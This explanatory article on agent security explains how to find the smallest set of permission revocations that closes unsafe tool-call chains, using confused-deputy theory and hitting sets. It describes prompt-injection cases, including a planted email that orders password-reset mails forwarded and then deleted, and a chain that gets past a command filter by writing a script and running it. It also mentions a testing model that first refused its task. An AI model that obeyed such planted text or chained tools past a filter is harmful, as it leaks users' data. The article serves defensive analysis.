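# Finding the minimal set of permission changes that closes every unsafe path in an AI agent's tools

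## What is an unsafe path through an agent's tools?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are functions that do things such as search an inbox or send a message. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model calls tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next call. In an example from *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary in a text file. The request leads to an email search, retrieval and a write to local storage, though the user doesn't specify any of these calls.

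A permission lets an agent call a tool, or call it with certain arguments or on certain data. An unsafe path is a sequence of permitted tool calls that ends in an outcome the policy forbids. The organisation that runs the agent sets this policy. Often each call on the path is acceptable on its own. Revoking every permission would close every unsafe path but leave the agent unable to do anything, so the practical problem is to find the smallest or least disruptive set of changes that closes them all.

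Unsafe paths can do more harm now that agents increasingly use tools that act on the outside world. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting tools to agents. Under MCP, a small program called a server provides one or more tools. Stein separates tools that read or analyse data from action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period. Downloads don't show whether anyone called a tool afterwards, but that limitation probably doesn't explain such a large shift.

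### Borrowed authority

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives all its input, including the user's request and a stranger's web page, as one run of text, and cannot reliably use an instruction's origin to decide whether to follow it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that email is a perfect way to deliver such text, since an attacker can write directly to the agent. A message might tell the agent that its owner wants all password reset emails forwarded to a new address and then deleted.

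Vendors have patched many attacks of this kind, but new ones keep appearing. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026, all through the same flaw. On December 5, 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described three similar methods, collectively called ReLeak, for stealing data through Microsoft's assistant without the victim clicking anything.

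Security engineers knew the underlying fault long before language models. Its usual name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had a licence to write files in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler's licence covered that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. The compiler was acting for both Tymshare and the user, and had no way to keep their authority separate. Hardy observes that the output code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong when they added the licence.

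Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat prompt injection as a variant of this fault, in which an outsider uses text to exploit the authority that the user gave the agent. They note that an inbox is both a source of data for the agent and a way for hostile instructions to reach it.

The classic remedy is least privilege, the principle that an agent should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it for both programs and users in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of possible interactions among privileged programs, which is the benefit relevant to unsafe paths.

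The principle is harder to apply to agents because an agent's job changes with each request. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to reach that page and write in the comment box, but needs nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and by then the agent may already have read text from a stranger.

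### Why checking permissions one at a time fails

An administrator who reviews an agent's tools one at a time, approving each one that is harmless by itself, can still approve an unsafe combination. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an MCP server offers two tools. One runs commands on the computer but refuses any that contain a dangerous instruction, such as `rm`, which deletes files. The other saves text to disk. An attacker has the agent save a script that contains `rm` and then run the script. The filter allows this because the command contains the script's name but not `rm`.

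Zha and colleagues ran a scanner over 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Of the 27,123 suspected flaws it reported, 8,422 (31%) were chains of tools. That percentage is a share of the scanner's reports, not an estimate of how common such flaws are. Hand checks on a sample of 100 servers give stronger evidence. The researchers reproduced 19 of 20 reported chains in a sandbox. When they ran only the final, harmful step of those 19, none caused the harm, so each chain depended on an earlier call.

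An unsafe path need not involve an attacker. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent preparing an executive summary. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises the two together and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent was authorised to make each call, but the email discloses salary data meant for internal use. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes a software maintenance agent that searches for a patch, downloads it, saves it as a script and runs it. Each step suits the task, but the agent ends up running a stranger's code on the machine. According to *ChainCaps*, *ChainFuzzer* found 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities across 19 of 20 real agent applications.

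The fault also occurs outside MCP. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) identifies it in any system where an agent chooses the order of calls while the checks consider each tool's policy in isolation.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured how little a tool-by-tool review for data theft would catch. It checked 12,230 MCP tools for three abilities: bringing in text from outside, reading private data, and sending data out. Of the 1,062 tools confirmed to have at least one of these abilities, 1,043 had exactly one. Only two had all three, so a reviewer looking for tools that could steal data on their own would have flagged only those two.

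The same researchers then assembled ten chains from popular tools and planted instructions in pages or emails that the agent would read. Nine chains leaked private data at least once in ten trials. A chain that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email leaked data in eight trials. One that read and forwarded messages within a single mail service leaked data in three. The tenth chain never leaked data, apparently because its tools were so unrelated that the model did not use them together.

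The results also depended heavily on the model. Zhao and colleagues tried the web-file-email chain on seven models, with three wordings of the planted instruction. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data with every wording. Three fixed wordings are a mild test, and an attacker who adapts may succeed more often. An unsafe path exists if the permissions allow it, regardless of how often a given model follows it, which can change with the next model or attack.

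### The office assistant

The worked example is an invented office assistant, and all its figures are invented too. It holds six permissions.

| Permission | What it allows | What it supplies to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| m | Read the inbox | Outsiders' text and private data |
| w | Read web pages from a cached index | Outsiders' text |
| f | Read private files | Private data |
| e | Send email | An outward channel |
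| h | Send web requests | An outward channel |
| c | Send calendar invitations | An outward channel |

The policy forbids private data from leaving the organisation on an outsider's instruction. This can happen only if the assistant reads outsiders' text containing the instruction, has access to private data, and has a channel for sending that data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

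A minimal unsafe set is a set of permissions that together allow a forbidden outcome, and no longer do if any one is removed. The assistant has six of them:

- {m, e}, {m, h} and {m, c}
- {w, f, e}, {w, f, h} and {w, f, c}

The inbox supplies both the instruction and the data for an attack, so the attack needs only a channel to send the data out. Without the inbox, an attack has to get its instruction from the web and its data from the files.

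The list assumes that web pages come from a cached index. Fetching a live page is itself a web request, and the requested address can carry stolen data, so with live fetching w would supply a channel as well as outsiders' text, and {w, f} would be unsafe on its own. The list also assumes that h returns no reply for the assistant to read, and that the private files contain nothing written by outsiders. If they included a supplier's invoice, f would be as dangerous as m. The list depends just as much on the policy, which treats {f, e} as safe because no outsider can give the instruction. Yet those two permissions are enough for the salary leak that Jiang and colleagues describe. An organisation that wanted to rule out that leak would need a stricter policy, which would produce a different list.

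In a typical week the assistant does 100 tasks.

| Tasks per week | Permissions each task needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | m and e | Answer an email |
| 10 | m and c | Turn an emailed request into a meeting |
| 25 | f | Summarise an internal report |
| 15 | w | Look up published information |
| 6 | w and f | Compare internal figures with public ones |
| 4 | h | Submit a form to a supplier's site |

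Each of the 50 tasks that start from the inbox, half of the total, needs a pair of permissions that is already a minimal unsafe set, so least privilege grants an unsafe set even when applied correctly. The other 50 tasks need only safe sets, but combining safe sets can produce an unsafe one. For example, comparing figures takes {w, f} and submitting a form takes {h}, so an assistant with both grants at once holds {w, f, h}, which is unsafe.

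### Computing what a set of permissions can reach

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes unsafe paths using a capability hypergraph. The hypergraph is made of rules, each with a set of preconditions *S* and a set of effects *T*. A rule fires only when everything in *S* is present, and it then makes everything in *T* available. Capabilities remain available once gained, even after a rule uses them. By contrast, an arrow in an ordinary graph runs from one item to another, and having the first is enough to get the second.

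The assistant translates into seven rules:

- m → {outsiders' text, private data}
- w → {outsiders' text}
- f → {private data}
- e → {channel}
- h → {channel}
- c → {channel}
- {outsiders' text, private data, channel} → {leak}

Only the last has more than one precondition, and it is the one that matters. (For real tools somebody has to extract such rules from code, descriptions or test runs, which is a problem in its own right.)

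The closure of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the rules can eventually produce from it. To compute it, begin with *C*₀ = *A*. At each step add the effects of every rule whose preconditions already lie in the current set:

*C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ ∪ {all effects *T* of rules with *S* ⊆ *C*ᵢ}

The process stops when a step adds nothing. Since every earlier step adds at least one capability, it cannot run for more steps than there are capabilities. A starting set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

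| Starting set | Step 1 adds | Step 2 adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {w, f} | outsiders' text, private data | nothing | safe |
| {h} | channel | nothing | safe |
| {w, f, h} | outsiders' text, private data, channel | leak | unsafe |
| {m, e} | outsiders' text, private data, channel | leak | unsafe |

A computer can do this quickly even for large rule sets. Spera's version keeps a count of each rule's missing preconditions and fires the rule when the count reaches zero. A rule never needs to be checked again after it fires, so the running time grows in proportion to the total size of the rules.

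Spera's central theorem is that the union of two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe, and an example with three capabilities, *a*, *b* and *z*, proves it. Let *z* be forbidden, and let the only rule be {*a*, *b*} → {*z*}. The rule needs both *a* and *b*, so it doesn't fire with either alone. Therefore cl({*a*}) = {*a*} and cl({*b*}) = {*b*}, and both sets are safe. With both, the rule fires and cl({*a*, *b*}) = {*a*, *b*, *z*}, so {*a*, *b*} is unsafe because its closure contains *z*.

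Checking each set separately can fail because of the joint rule. If every rule had a single precondition, anything reachable from two sets together would already be reachable from one of them, and separate checks would be sound. A diagram that links tools only in pairs may therefore not show the danger, unless its author adds an artificial node to stand for "both of these at once". For the same reason, an organisation that certifies agents or tools separately, however carefully, has no guarantee that the combination is safe.

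The mathematics is simple, as Spera acknowledges. Logicians already knew that joint conditions have this effect, and security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. The paper adds a precise statement of the effect for AI agents. Some of its other claims, about computational complexity and a diminishing-returns property called submodularity, are mistaken, but the closure and this theorem don't depend on them. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the rules are equivalent to a simple fragment of Datalog, a language of if-then rules from database research. In Datalog terms, the theorem is the familiar fact that two sets of facts can together imply something that neither implies alone. The translation is useful because database researchers already have methods for updating such conclusions when a rule changes, without recomputing everything.

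Every subset of a safe set is also safe. If *B* is a subset of *A*, any rule that fires from *B* also fires from *A*, so cl(*B*) is contained in cl(*A*). So if cl(*A*) contains nothing forbidden, neither does cl(*B*).

This means that removing a permission can never open a new unsafe path in the model, so revocations don't have to be checked against one another. It also means that a list of minimal unsafe sets is enough to identify every unsafe combination. A combination of the assistant's six permissions is unsafe exactly when it contains one of the six sets listed above, so there is no need to examine all 64 combinations.

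The guarantee holds because no rule in the model depends on something being absent. Real deployments can break that condition. If one of the assistant's tools stripped private data from outgoing messages, revoking it could open a path that had been closed, and rules of this form cannot express that. Protective tools like this have to stay off the list of removable permissions.

Joint preconditions are common in ordinary tool use. Spera examined 900 multi-tool trajectories (records of the steps in a task) from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint dependency in 383 of them, or 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The share was 47.4% in ToolBench G3 and 36.5% in TaskBench DAG. Most of these dependencies are presumably harmless. In Spera's example, an agent booking a trip needs both a price and a visa check before it can reserve the flight. The 42.6% figure therefore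 indicates how often a pairwise diagram would misdescribe what tools need from one another, not how often paths are unsafe.

The labels behind it vary in quality. For ToolBench, Spera used an automated rule that marks a trajectory when some capability in it needed several others together and could not have followed from any one of them. TaskBench comes with its own graphs of which tools depend on which, and Spera treated those as correct. Two people also labelled a tenth of the trajectories by hand. Their agreement on the ToolBench portion, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two people agreed well, but their agreement does not show how often the automated rule was right, and Spera accepts that the rule may systematically count too many or too few. The same team ran both benchmarks through the same process, and replications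 on two more, AgentBench and Gorilla, were still pending when the paper appeared.

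## How are the unsafe paths found, and which ones are missed?

The office assistant's seven rules are few enough to write by hand. A real agent can have more than a hundred tools, and somebody has to model what each one reads, what it can change, and which results the agent can carry from one tool to another. A repair leaves open any path missing from that model.

### Reading the agent's source code

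Developers often build agents on a framework, a software library that connects a language model to tools, memory and other agents. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that builds a dependency graph from the source code of such an agent. The nodes are agents, prompts, language models, tools, memory and controls such as approval steps. The edges show which parts belong to which agent, what can run after what, and where information can flow.

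In one example, a research agent can search the web and an operations agent can send email. Neither has both tools, but the research agent can hand its work to the operations agent, and the two share a memory. Text from a web page can therefore influence an email. An ordinary code analyser follows function calls and can miss this link, because the handover appears only as a setting in the framework.

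AgentFlow then searches the graph for sensitive tools that a prompt could influence. It reports a prompt source, an agent and a tool together when:

- information can flow from the prompt source to the agent;
- the agent can cause the tool to run, directly or through other agents; and
- the agent can supply the tool's arguments.

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 open-source Python projects, at a median of 14 seconds each, and it flagged 238 (4.4%). Two of the researchers checked 100 reports by hand and judged 73 correct. They also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The main causes were tools that a program attaches only while it is running and home-made wrappers around commands. Because unflagged projects far outnumber flagged ones, a miss rate like that could mean AgentFlow missed more risks than it found.

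*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, which works in the opposite direction. It finds each sensitive operation in source code, such as running a command or deleting a file, and traces backwards to see whether text from the agent can affect it. For each operation, it outputs a small graph that includes any guard it finds along the way. Cui shows why this is useful with three tools that contain the same command. One passes the agent's text straight to the command, another first overwrites the text with a fixed value, and the third checks the text against a list of allowed values.

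In 67 code repositories, AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations. It found a possible guard for 13% of them and evidence of a link to an input for 41%. It found such evidence for 84% of file-writing operations but only 2% of browser operations. Its tracing doesn't follow values through a whole program, so it describes the end of an unsafe path better than the full sequence.

### Deriving attacks from a description

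*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) works from a description of the application and needs no source code. The description covers the agents, their tools and connections, their contact with the outside world, and the language model behind each agent. *ATAG* combines this with a database of known attacks on particular language models, which had 44 records at publication. Handwritten Datalog rules then determine which attacks are possible. Each rule requires several conditions at once, like the joint rule in the capability hypergraph. The output is an attack graph, a diagram of the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal, with the paths ranked by estimated risk.

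The researchers tried ATAG on a trip planner and an automatic email responder, and it reproduced the attacks they had devised for each. This shows that the rules can express such attacks, but it is little evidence of whether ATAG would find unfamiliar ones, since the researchers wrote the rules with these attacks in mind. They left larger applications to future work.

The email responder also shows how an overly specific rule can hide a path. In the researchers' attack, a first email tricks the application into revealing its instructions, and a second uses that knowledge to extract private messages. Their rule for data leakage requires the first step to succeed. If a developer stopped the application from revealing its instructions, the graph would no longer show the leak, even though an attacker who guessed the instructions well enough could still skip the first email and send the second.

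### Testing a running agent

Another approach is to run the agent and see what goes wrong. *AGENTGUARD* (Chen and Cong, 2025) uses the agent's own language model to list its tools, propose unsafe sequences of calls, write test cases and run them in a controlled environment. For each sequence that causes harm, the model drafts a rule for SELinux, a Linux access-control system, and repeats the test to see whether the rule blocks the harm. The output is a report of the confirmed sequences, their test cases and the rules that worked.

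Chen and Cong built AgentGuard for a hackathon and tested it on only one coding agent, Aider, running on GPT-4o. The language model first refused the task, then proposed attacks using tools it didn't have, such as a program for logging in to remote computers. Making it list its tools first reduced the problem. Most of its test cases ran without errors, but only a few of its SELinux rules worked. The others often failed because they relied on file labels that didn't exist. The method also makes the strong assumption that the language model under test won't hide dangerous sequences.

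*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) splits the search into two stages. A language model first lists sequences of calls that a real user might trigger and describes how each could go wrong. It then turns these descriptions into test cases. This covers the possibilities more efficiently because there are far fewer general descriptions than possible test cases.

A language model working alone can miss most of the chains. Zha and colleagues ran one and their own scanner on the same sample of 100 servers. The language model found six confirmed chains, while the scanner found those six and 13 more. The language model also proposed chains whose tools had no file or data in common, so the later step had nothing to work on.

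A test that finds an unsafe path is strong evidence that the path exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there are none, because there are always sequences of tool calls that nobody tried.

### Searching every sequence up to a fixed length

Bounded model checking searches every sequence of up to *K* calls for a forbidden outcome, instead of sampling them. The user chooses *K*. The checker returns either a counterexample, which is a concrete sequence that breaks the policy, or the result that the formal model contains no such sequence of up to *K* calls. It does not need to predict the language model's behaviour, because it assumes that the language model may make any permitted call at any point, as if an attacker controlled it.

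Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies the technique to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular jobs. The inputs are the skill's declared capabilities, the rules for admitting or denying calls, and *K*. If a skill declares *D* capabilities, each call has *D* + 1 possible values, where the extra one stands for anything undeclared. The number of sequences of length *K* is therefore:

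(*D* + 1)ᴷ

With ten capabilities and eight calls, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences, which a computer can check one by one. With 100 calls there are too many to check this way, though a logic solver can sometimes settle the question without listing them all. Metere reports that the solver Z3 found no violation within 100 calls for one example skill. However, the published software checks every sequence one by one by default. The evaluation consists of that example and 53 unit tests, with no trial on a large collection of real skills.

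Which unsafe paths a checker finds depends on the outcome it forbids as much as on path length. Metere's checker looks for changes to the outside world that the audit log doesn't record as approved. If the office assistant read a planted email and then sent private data to a stranger, the checker wouldn't flag it as long as the log recorded both calls as approved. To find the assistant's unsafe paths, the checker would have to search for the leak itself.

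A search bound that is too short could give false reassurance. An attack through the inbox takes two calls, one to read the message and one to send the data, so with *K* = 2 the checker would find {m, e}, {m, h} and {m, c}. An attack through the web takes three calls, to read a page, read a file and send the data, so the checker would miss {w, f, e}, {w, f, h} and {w, f, c}. An administrator who relied on this search could revoke m, see no remaining counterexample, and leave those three sets open. With *K* = 3, the checker would find all six.

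In a model like the assistant's, where capabilities are never lost, repeating a call adds nothing, so the number of permissions is always a sufficient bound on path length. Real attacks can be longer because they may call one tool several times with different arguments, for example to save a script in pieces. For sessions longer than this bound, Metere relies on checking the audit log while the agent runs, but this check would also miss a leak made up of approved calls.

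### Tools that reach more than they declare

A longer search doesn't help if the model is wrong about what a tool can do. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in MCP servers that run on a user's computer. Such a server typically has the same access to files as the user, regardless of how its tools are described. The researchers compare the files an attacker can make a tool touch with the files its purpose justifies. If the first set includes files outside the second, the tool has undeclared reach.

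One case was Anthropic's server for Git, a system that tracks changes to files. Its `git_add` tool was supposed to record files only from a chosen project folder, but it accepted paths that led outside the folder. An attacker could make it record a private key, and a later call to display the changes would return the key. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

Of the 4,806 servers that Huang and colleagues classified, 787 (16.4%) showed some access to files although file handling was not their stated function. Many of these are probably harmless, since a note-taking tool has to save its notes somewhere. The evidence is firmer for 150 cases that the researchers confirmed by running them. In each, the attack worked on an unprotected computer, and a sandbox blocked it while still allowing normal use. A language model helped decide which files each tool should be able to reach, and the researchers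 did not measure how accurate those decisions were. They tested chosen sequences and did not search systematically for chains across tools.

A repair can miss an unsafe path when a tool has access that its declaration omits. Suppose the office assistant's h, which submits web forms, can also attach any file whose path it receives. Then h supplies both private data and a channel, so {w, h} is unsafe. An administrator could revoke m and f, closing all six sets on the original list, and still leave this path open.

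An agent's environment can also give it a capability that the designers never listed. For example, if a misconfiguration connected a supposedly isolated test environment to the internet, an agent inside could reach outside systems. The designers' model would not include that connection, so a search of the model would find no path to those systems, however long the sequences it tried.

A code analyser can miss vulnerable servers because it can't properly parse the language they're written in. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), an analyser with this problem caught both Python servers in a set of nine deliberately vulnerable ones, but none of the seven written in JavaScript. A companion program that ran the servers caught all nine.

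*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) reports a similar failure. A checker caught all eight flaws planted in one application, but in a second it found only three of the 11 exposed functions that could reach a dangerous operation. It had followed one type of internal message but not another, and had missed an alternative form of a module's name. As a useful safeguard against omissions, the checker will not run if the code contains a destination that the declared map leaves out.

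### Shells and tools that start other agents

A shell tool runs whatever command it receives, so its name is almost no guide to what it can do. To examine this, Takashita had a commercial coding agent list every tool available to it in one session and classify each by its effects. Of the 143 tools, only 43 were visible at the start, and the other 100 appeared after the agent loaded them with a search tool. A model built from the opening list would have missed 70% of the tools but none of the ten types of effect.

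For each effect, Takashita then considered removing every tool that could produce it, except the shell.

| Effect | Tools visible at start | Tools loaded later | Still possible through the shell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Start a process | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Reach the network | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Change the code repository | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| Read secrets stored in the environment | 1 | 0 | Yes |
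| Change an external service | 12 | 28 | No |
| Publish something | 1 | 9 | No |
| Contact a person | 7 | 4 | No |
| Start another agent | 6 | 0 | No |
| Act at a future time | 4 | 1 | No |

Half the effects remained possible. The other half needed a credential that the shell lacked, such as an account for sending messages, so missing credentials, rather than the list of banned tools, limited the shell. Removing only the shell would have eliminated just one effect, reading secrets, because other tools could produce the rest.

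This evidence comes from one session, in which the agent classified the tools from their descriptions. The inventory doesn't show which calls a user would have had to approve. But the mechanism applies to any agent with a shell. If the office assistant gained a shell with access to private files and the open internet, the shell would be a minimal unsafe set by itself, because it would supply outsiders' text, private data and a channel for sending that data out.

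Tools that start other agents can leave an unsafe path open when an administrator restricts the first agent but not the ones it starts. A new agent with exactly the same permissions as the first can't produce any new type of effect. But if the office assistant loses e, h and c and can still start an agent that holds the original six permissions, it can delegate the whole attack. The model therefore has to treat everything the new agent holds as available to the assistant. It also has to include messages between agents, since two agents can each hold a harmless part of an unsafe set, as in Wang and colleagues' example of search and email.

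These tools also make it harder to choose a search bound. Takashita counted six effects in the session that could outlast a reset of the agent's working memory, including scheduling a future action, changing the code repository and starting another agent. An attack can therefore begin in one session and finish in another, and a checker that treats sessions separately will miss it. Requiring approval for each new agent does not guarantee a limit on the number of agents. If every agent asks to start *b* others, and a reviewer approves each request with probability *p*, the expected number of agents grows with each generation when *p* exceeds 1/*b*. With four requests per agent, that happens above an approval rate of 25%.

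### Paths that cannot occur

One response to missing paths is to include every path that the analysis cannot rule out. Some guesswork is unavoidable, because *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, proves that no procedure can decide for every possible agent whether it will ever exceed a fixed set of permissions. The proof uses an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and takes a forbidden action if the program finishes. Checking every such agent correctly would require deciding whether any given program finishes, which is the halting problem and is known to be unsolvable. The closure of the assistant's rules is still easy to compute because it depends on a finite list of rules, not on the behaviour of arbitrary code.

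Cautious analysers produce more false alarms so that they miss fewer unsafe paths. For example, Metere's code analysis treats a script as capable of everything if it can run text as code. The resulting model may contain spurious paths, which cannot occur in practice, and closing them makes the agent less useful without making it safer.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, measured how much extra checking can help by searching for dangerous chains among 13,598 skills that had passed a marketplace's security review. Their graph connects two skills only if the first skill's output fits the second's input, the agent can see that output and control that input, and the skills' files provide evidence for both. They then replayed the flow of data and had a language model judge whether a plausible task would join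 the steps.

In attacks on agents running the language model GLM-5.1, chains from a graph search alone worked 18.2% of the time. The 612 chains that also passed the later checks worked 85.6% of the time. An administrator who acted on the unchecked list would have restricted many skills because of chains that failed in testing, though some of those chains may work on a different language model.

Spurious paths often come from overlooked safeguards. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in real agent software. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or limits on use that prevented a vulnerability under the tested conditions. A model that recorded only the dangerous operations could not have distinguished those 20 from the other two. Cui chose these cases for study, so they don't give a general rate of false alarms.

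An analyser can also report a real path that ends in a harmless operation. In the AgentFlow audit, 25 of the 27 incorrect reports were of this kind, ending in operations such as reading a local file, running a read-only database query or using a calculator. But what counts as harmless depends on the policy. Reading a private file would be one of the three parts of an attack on the office assistant, so an analyser tuned to ignore file reads would miss {w, f, e}.

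A spurious path can lead an administrator to revoke a permission needlessly, as the assistant's calendar permission, c, shows. Suppose the calendar system rejects every invitation to an address outside the organisation. Then c is not an outward channel, and {m, c} and {w, f, c} are safe. Revoking c to close them would lose ten tasks a week and remove no risk. The administrator could avoid this by confirming the restriction and adding it to the model, which is justified for as long as the setting stays in place. One failed attack wouldn't justify the change, because the language model might not have followed the planted instruction that time.

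## What makes a set of permission changes minimal?

Once an administrator has a list of the minimal unsafe sets, they need to choose a minimal set of permissions to revoke. "Minimal" has three common meanings, and for the office assistant they don't all lead to the same repair. For now, the administrator can only remove whole permissions. Narrower changes, such as limiting whom the assistant can email, come later.

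### Permissions as constraints

A constraint solver is a program that looks for a way to meet many requirements at once. Any solution must meet the hard constraints but can violate soft constraints when necessary. In a permission repair, the hard constraints are the rules of the model and a ban on every forbidden outcome. Each soft constraint requires one permission to stay granted.

The office assistant therefore has eight hard constraints (its seven rules and "no leak") and six soft constraints, one for each permission. These constraints cannot all hold, because the rules produce a leak when the assistant has all six permissions.

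A set of permissions *A* is safe exactly when keeping everything in *A* is compatible with the hard constraints. If the closure cl(*A*) contains the leak, the rules force the leak to happen, which violates the "no leak" constraint. If it doesn't, setting everything in cl(*A*) to true and everything else to false satisfies every constraint. A solver can therefore check whether a set of permissions is safe using only the constraints, with no special handling for agents.

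Let *P* be the set of all the agent's permissions. A subset *M* of *P* is a minimal correction set if *P* \ *M* (*P* without the members of *M*) is safe, but adding back any single permission from *M* makes it unsafe.

In constraint solving, a minimal unsafe set is usually called a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS), and a minimal correction set is abbreviated MCS.

### Why every repair is a hitting set

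The minimal correction sets are provably exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal unsafe sets.

Suppose an administrator removes a set *M* of permissions. The remaining permissions are unsafe exactly when they include a whole minimal unsafe set, meaning one that shares no member with *M*. So *M* is a correction set exactly when it shares a member with every minimal unsafe set, which is the definition of a hitting set. The minimal correction sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets.

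The theorem also holds in reverse, so the minimal unsafe sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction sets. If a set *A* shares no permission with some correction set *M*, then *A* lies inside *P* \ *M*, so it is safe. If *A* is safe, an administrator can keep adding permissions to it until any further addition would make it unsafe. The permissions left out then form a minimal correction set that shares no permission with *A*. A set is therefore unsafe exactly when it hits every minimal correction set.

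A permission that is unsafe by itself, such as an unrestricted shell, therefore belongs to every correction set, so every repair must remove or restrict it.

### From faulty circuits to constraint solvers

The theorem comes from research on diagnosing broken machines. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components whose failure would explain a machine's behavior. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given that behavior. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflict sets. The theorem applies to permissions when "this component works" is replaced with "this permission stays granted".

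Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits using five logic gates. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but it outputs a sum of 1 and a carry of 0. The wrong sum means that at least one of the gates X₁ and X₂ has failed. The wrong carry means that at least one of X₁, A₂ and O₁ has failed. The minimal hitting sets of {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, A₂, O₁} are {X₁}, {X₂, A₂} and {X₂, O₁}, so the possible diagnoses are that X₁ has failed, or that X₂ has failed along with either A₂ or O₁.

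De Kleer and Williams reached the same result independently, though Reiter notes that they did not derive it from formal definitions. Reiter also gave an algorithm for finding all diagnoses. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that the algorithm, as Reiter described it, could miss some of them, and published a corrected version. The theorem was still sound, but a similar error in a permission repair algorithm could cause it to miss the least disruptive set of changes.

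In *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints* (2008), Liffiton and Sakallah state both directions of the theorem for constraint systems in general. They credit Bailey and Stuckey, and Birnbaum and Lozinskii, with noticing the connection independently, and cite Birnbaum and Lozinskii for a proof. They contributed a practical method that first finds all the minimal correction sets, which is usually easier, and then computes their hitting sets to get every minimal unsatisfiable subset. They wanted the full list because other conflicts can remain after one is fixed.

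Researchers still use the theorem. For example, *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) applies it to statistical tests with contradictory results, where a correction set is a set of results to discard.

### The office assistant's three repairs

The assistant's minimal unsafe sets are {m, e}, {m, h}, {m, c}, {w, f, e}, {w, f, h} and {w, f, c}. We can find every minimal hitting set by considering two cases, one where the administrator removes all three outward channels and one where at least one remains.

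Removing e, h and c closes every unsafe path, because every unsafe set contains at least one of these channels. All three removals are necessary, because restoring any one of them would complete an unsafe set with m.

Suppose at least one channel, *x*, stays. The sets {m, *x*} and {w, f, *x*} are both unsafe, so the administrator must remove m and either w or f. Removing {m, w} or {m, f} is enough, because each pair hits all six sets. Any other correction set that leaves a channel contains one of these pairs, so it isn't minimal.

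The minimal correction sets are therefore {m, w}, {m, f} and {e, h, c}, and there are no others.

| Permissions removed | Permissions kept | Tasks lost per week | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, w | f, e, h, c | 40 + 10 + 15 + 6 = 71 | 29 |
| m, f | w, e, h, c | 40 + 10 + 25 + 6 = 81 | 19 |
| e, h, c | m, w, f | 40 + 10 + 4 = 54 | 46 |

The repair that removes the most permissions loses the fewest tasks. Any correction set loses the 50 inbox tasks, because each needs an unsafe pair of permissions, so the repairs differ only in how many of the other 50 tasks they lose. Removing the three channels loses the four supplier-form tasks. Removing {m, w} loses 21 and removing {m, f} loses 31, because the assistant uses web pages and private files much more often than it submits forms.

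We can check this working with the reverse theorem. A set that hits both {m, w} and {m, f} must contain either m or both w and f. To hit {e, h, c}, it must also contain one of the three channels. Combining each of the two options with each of the three channels gives the six original unsafe sets.

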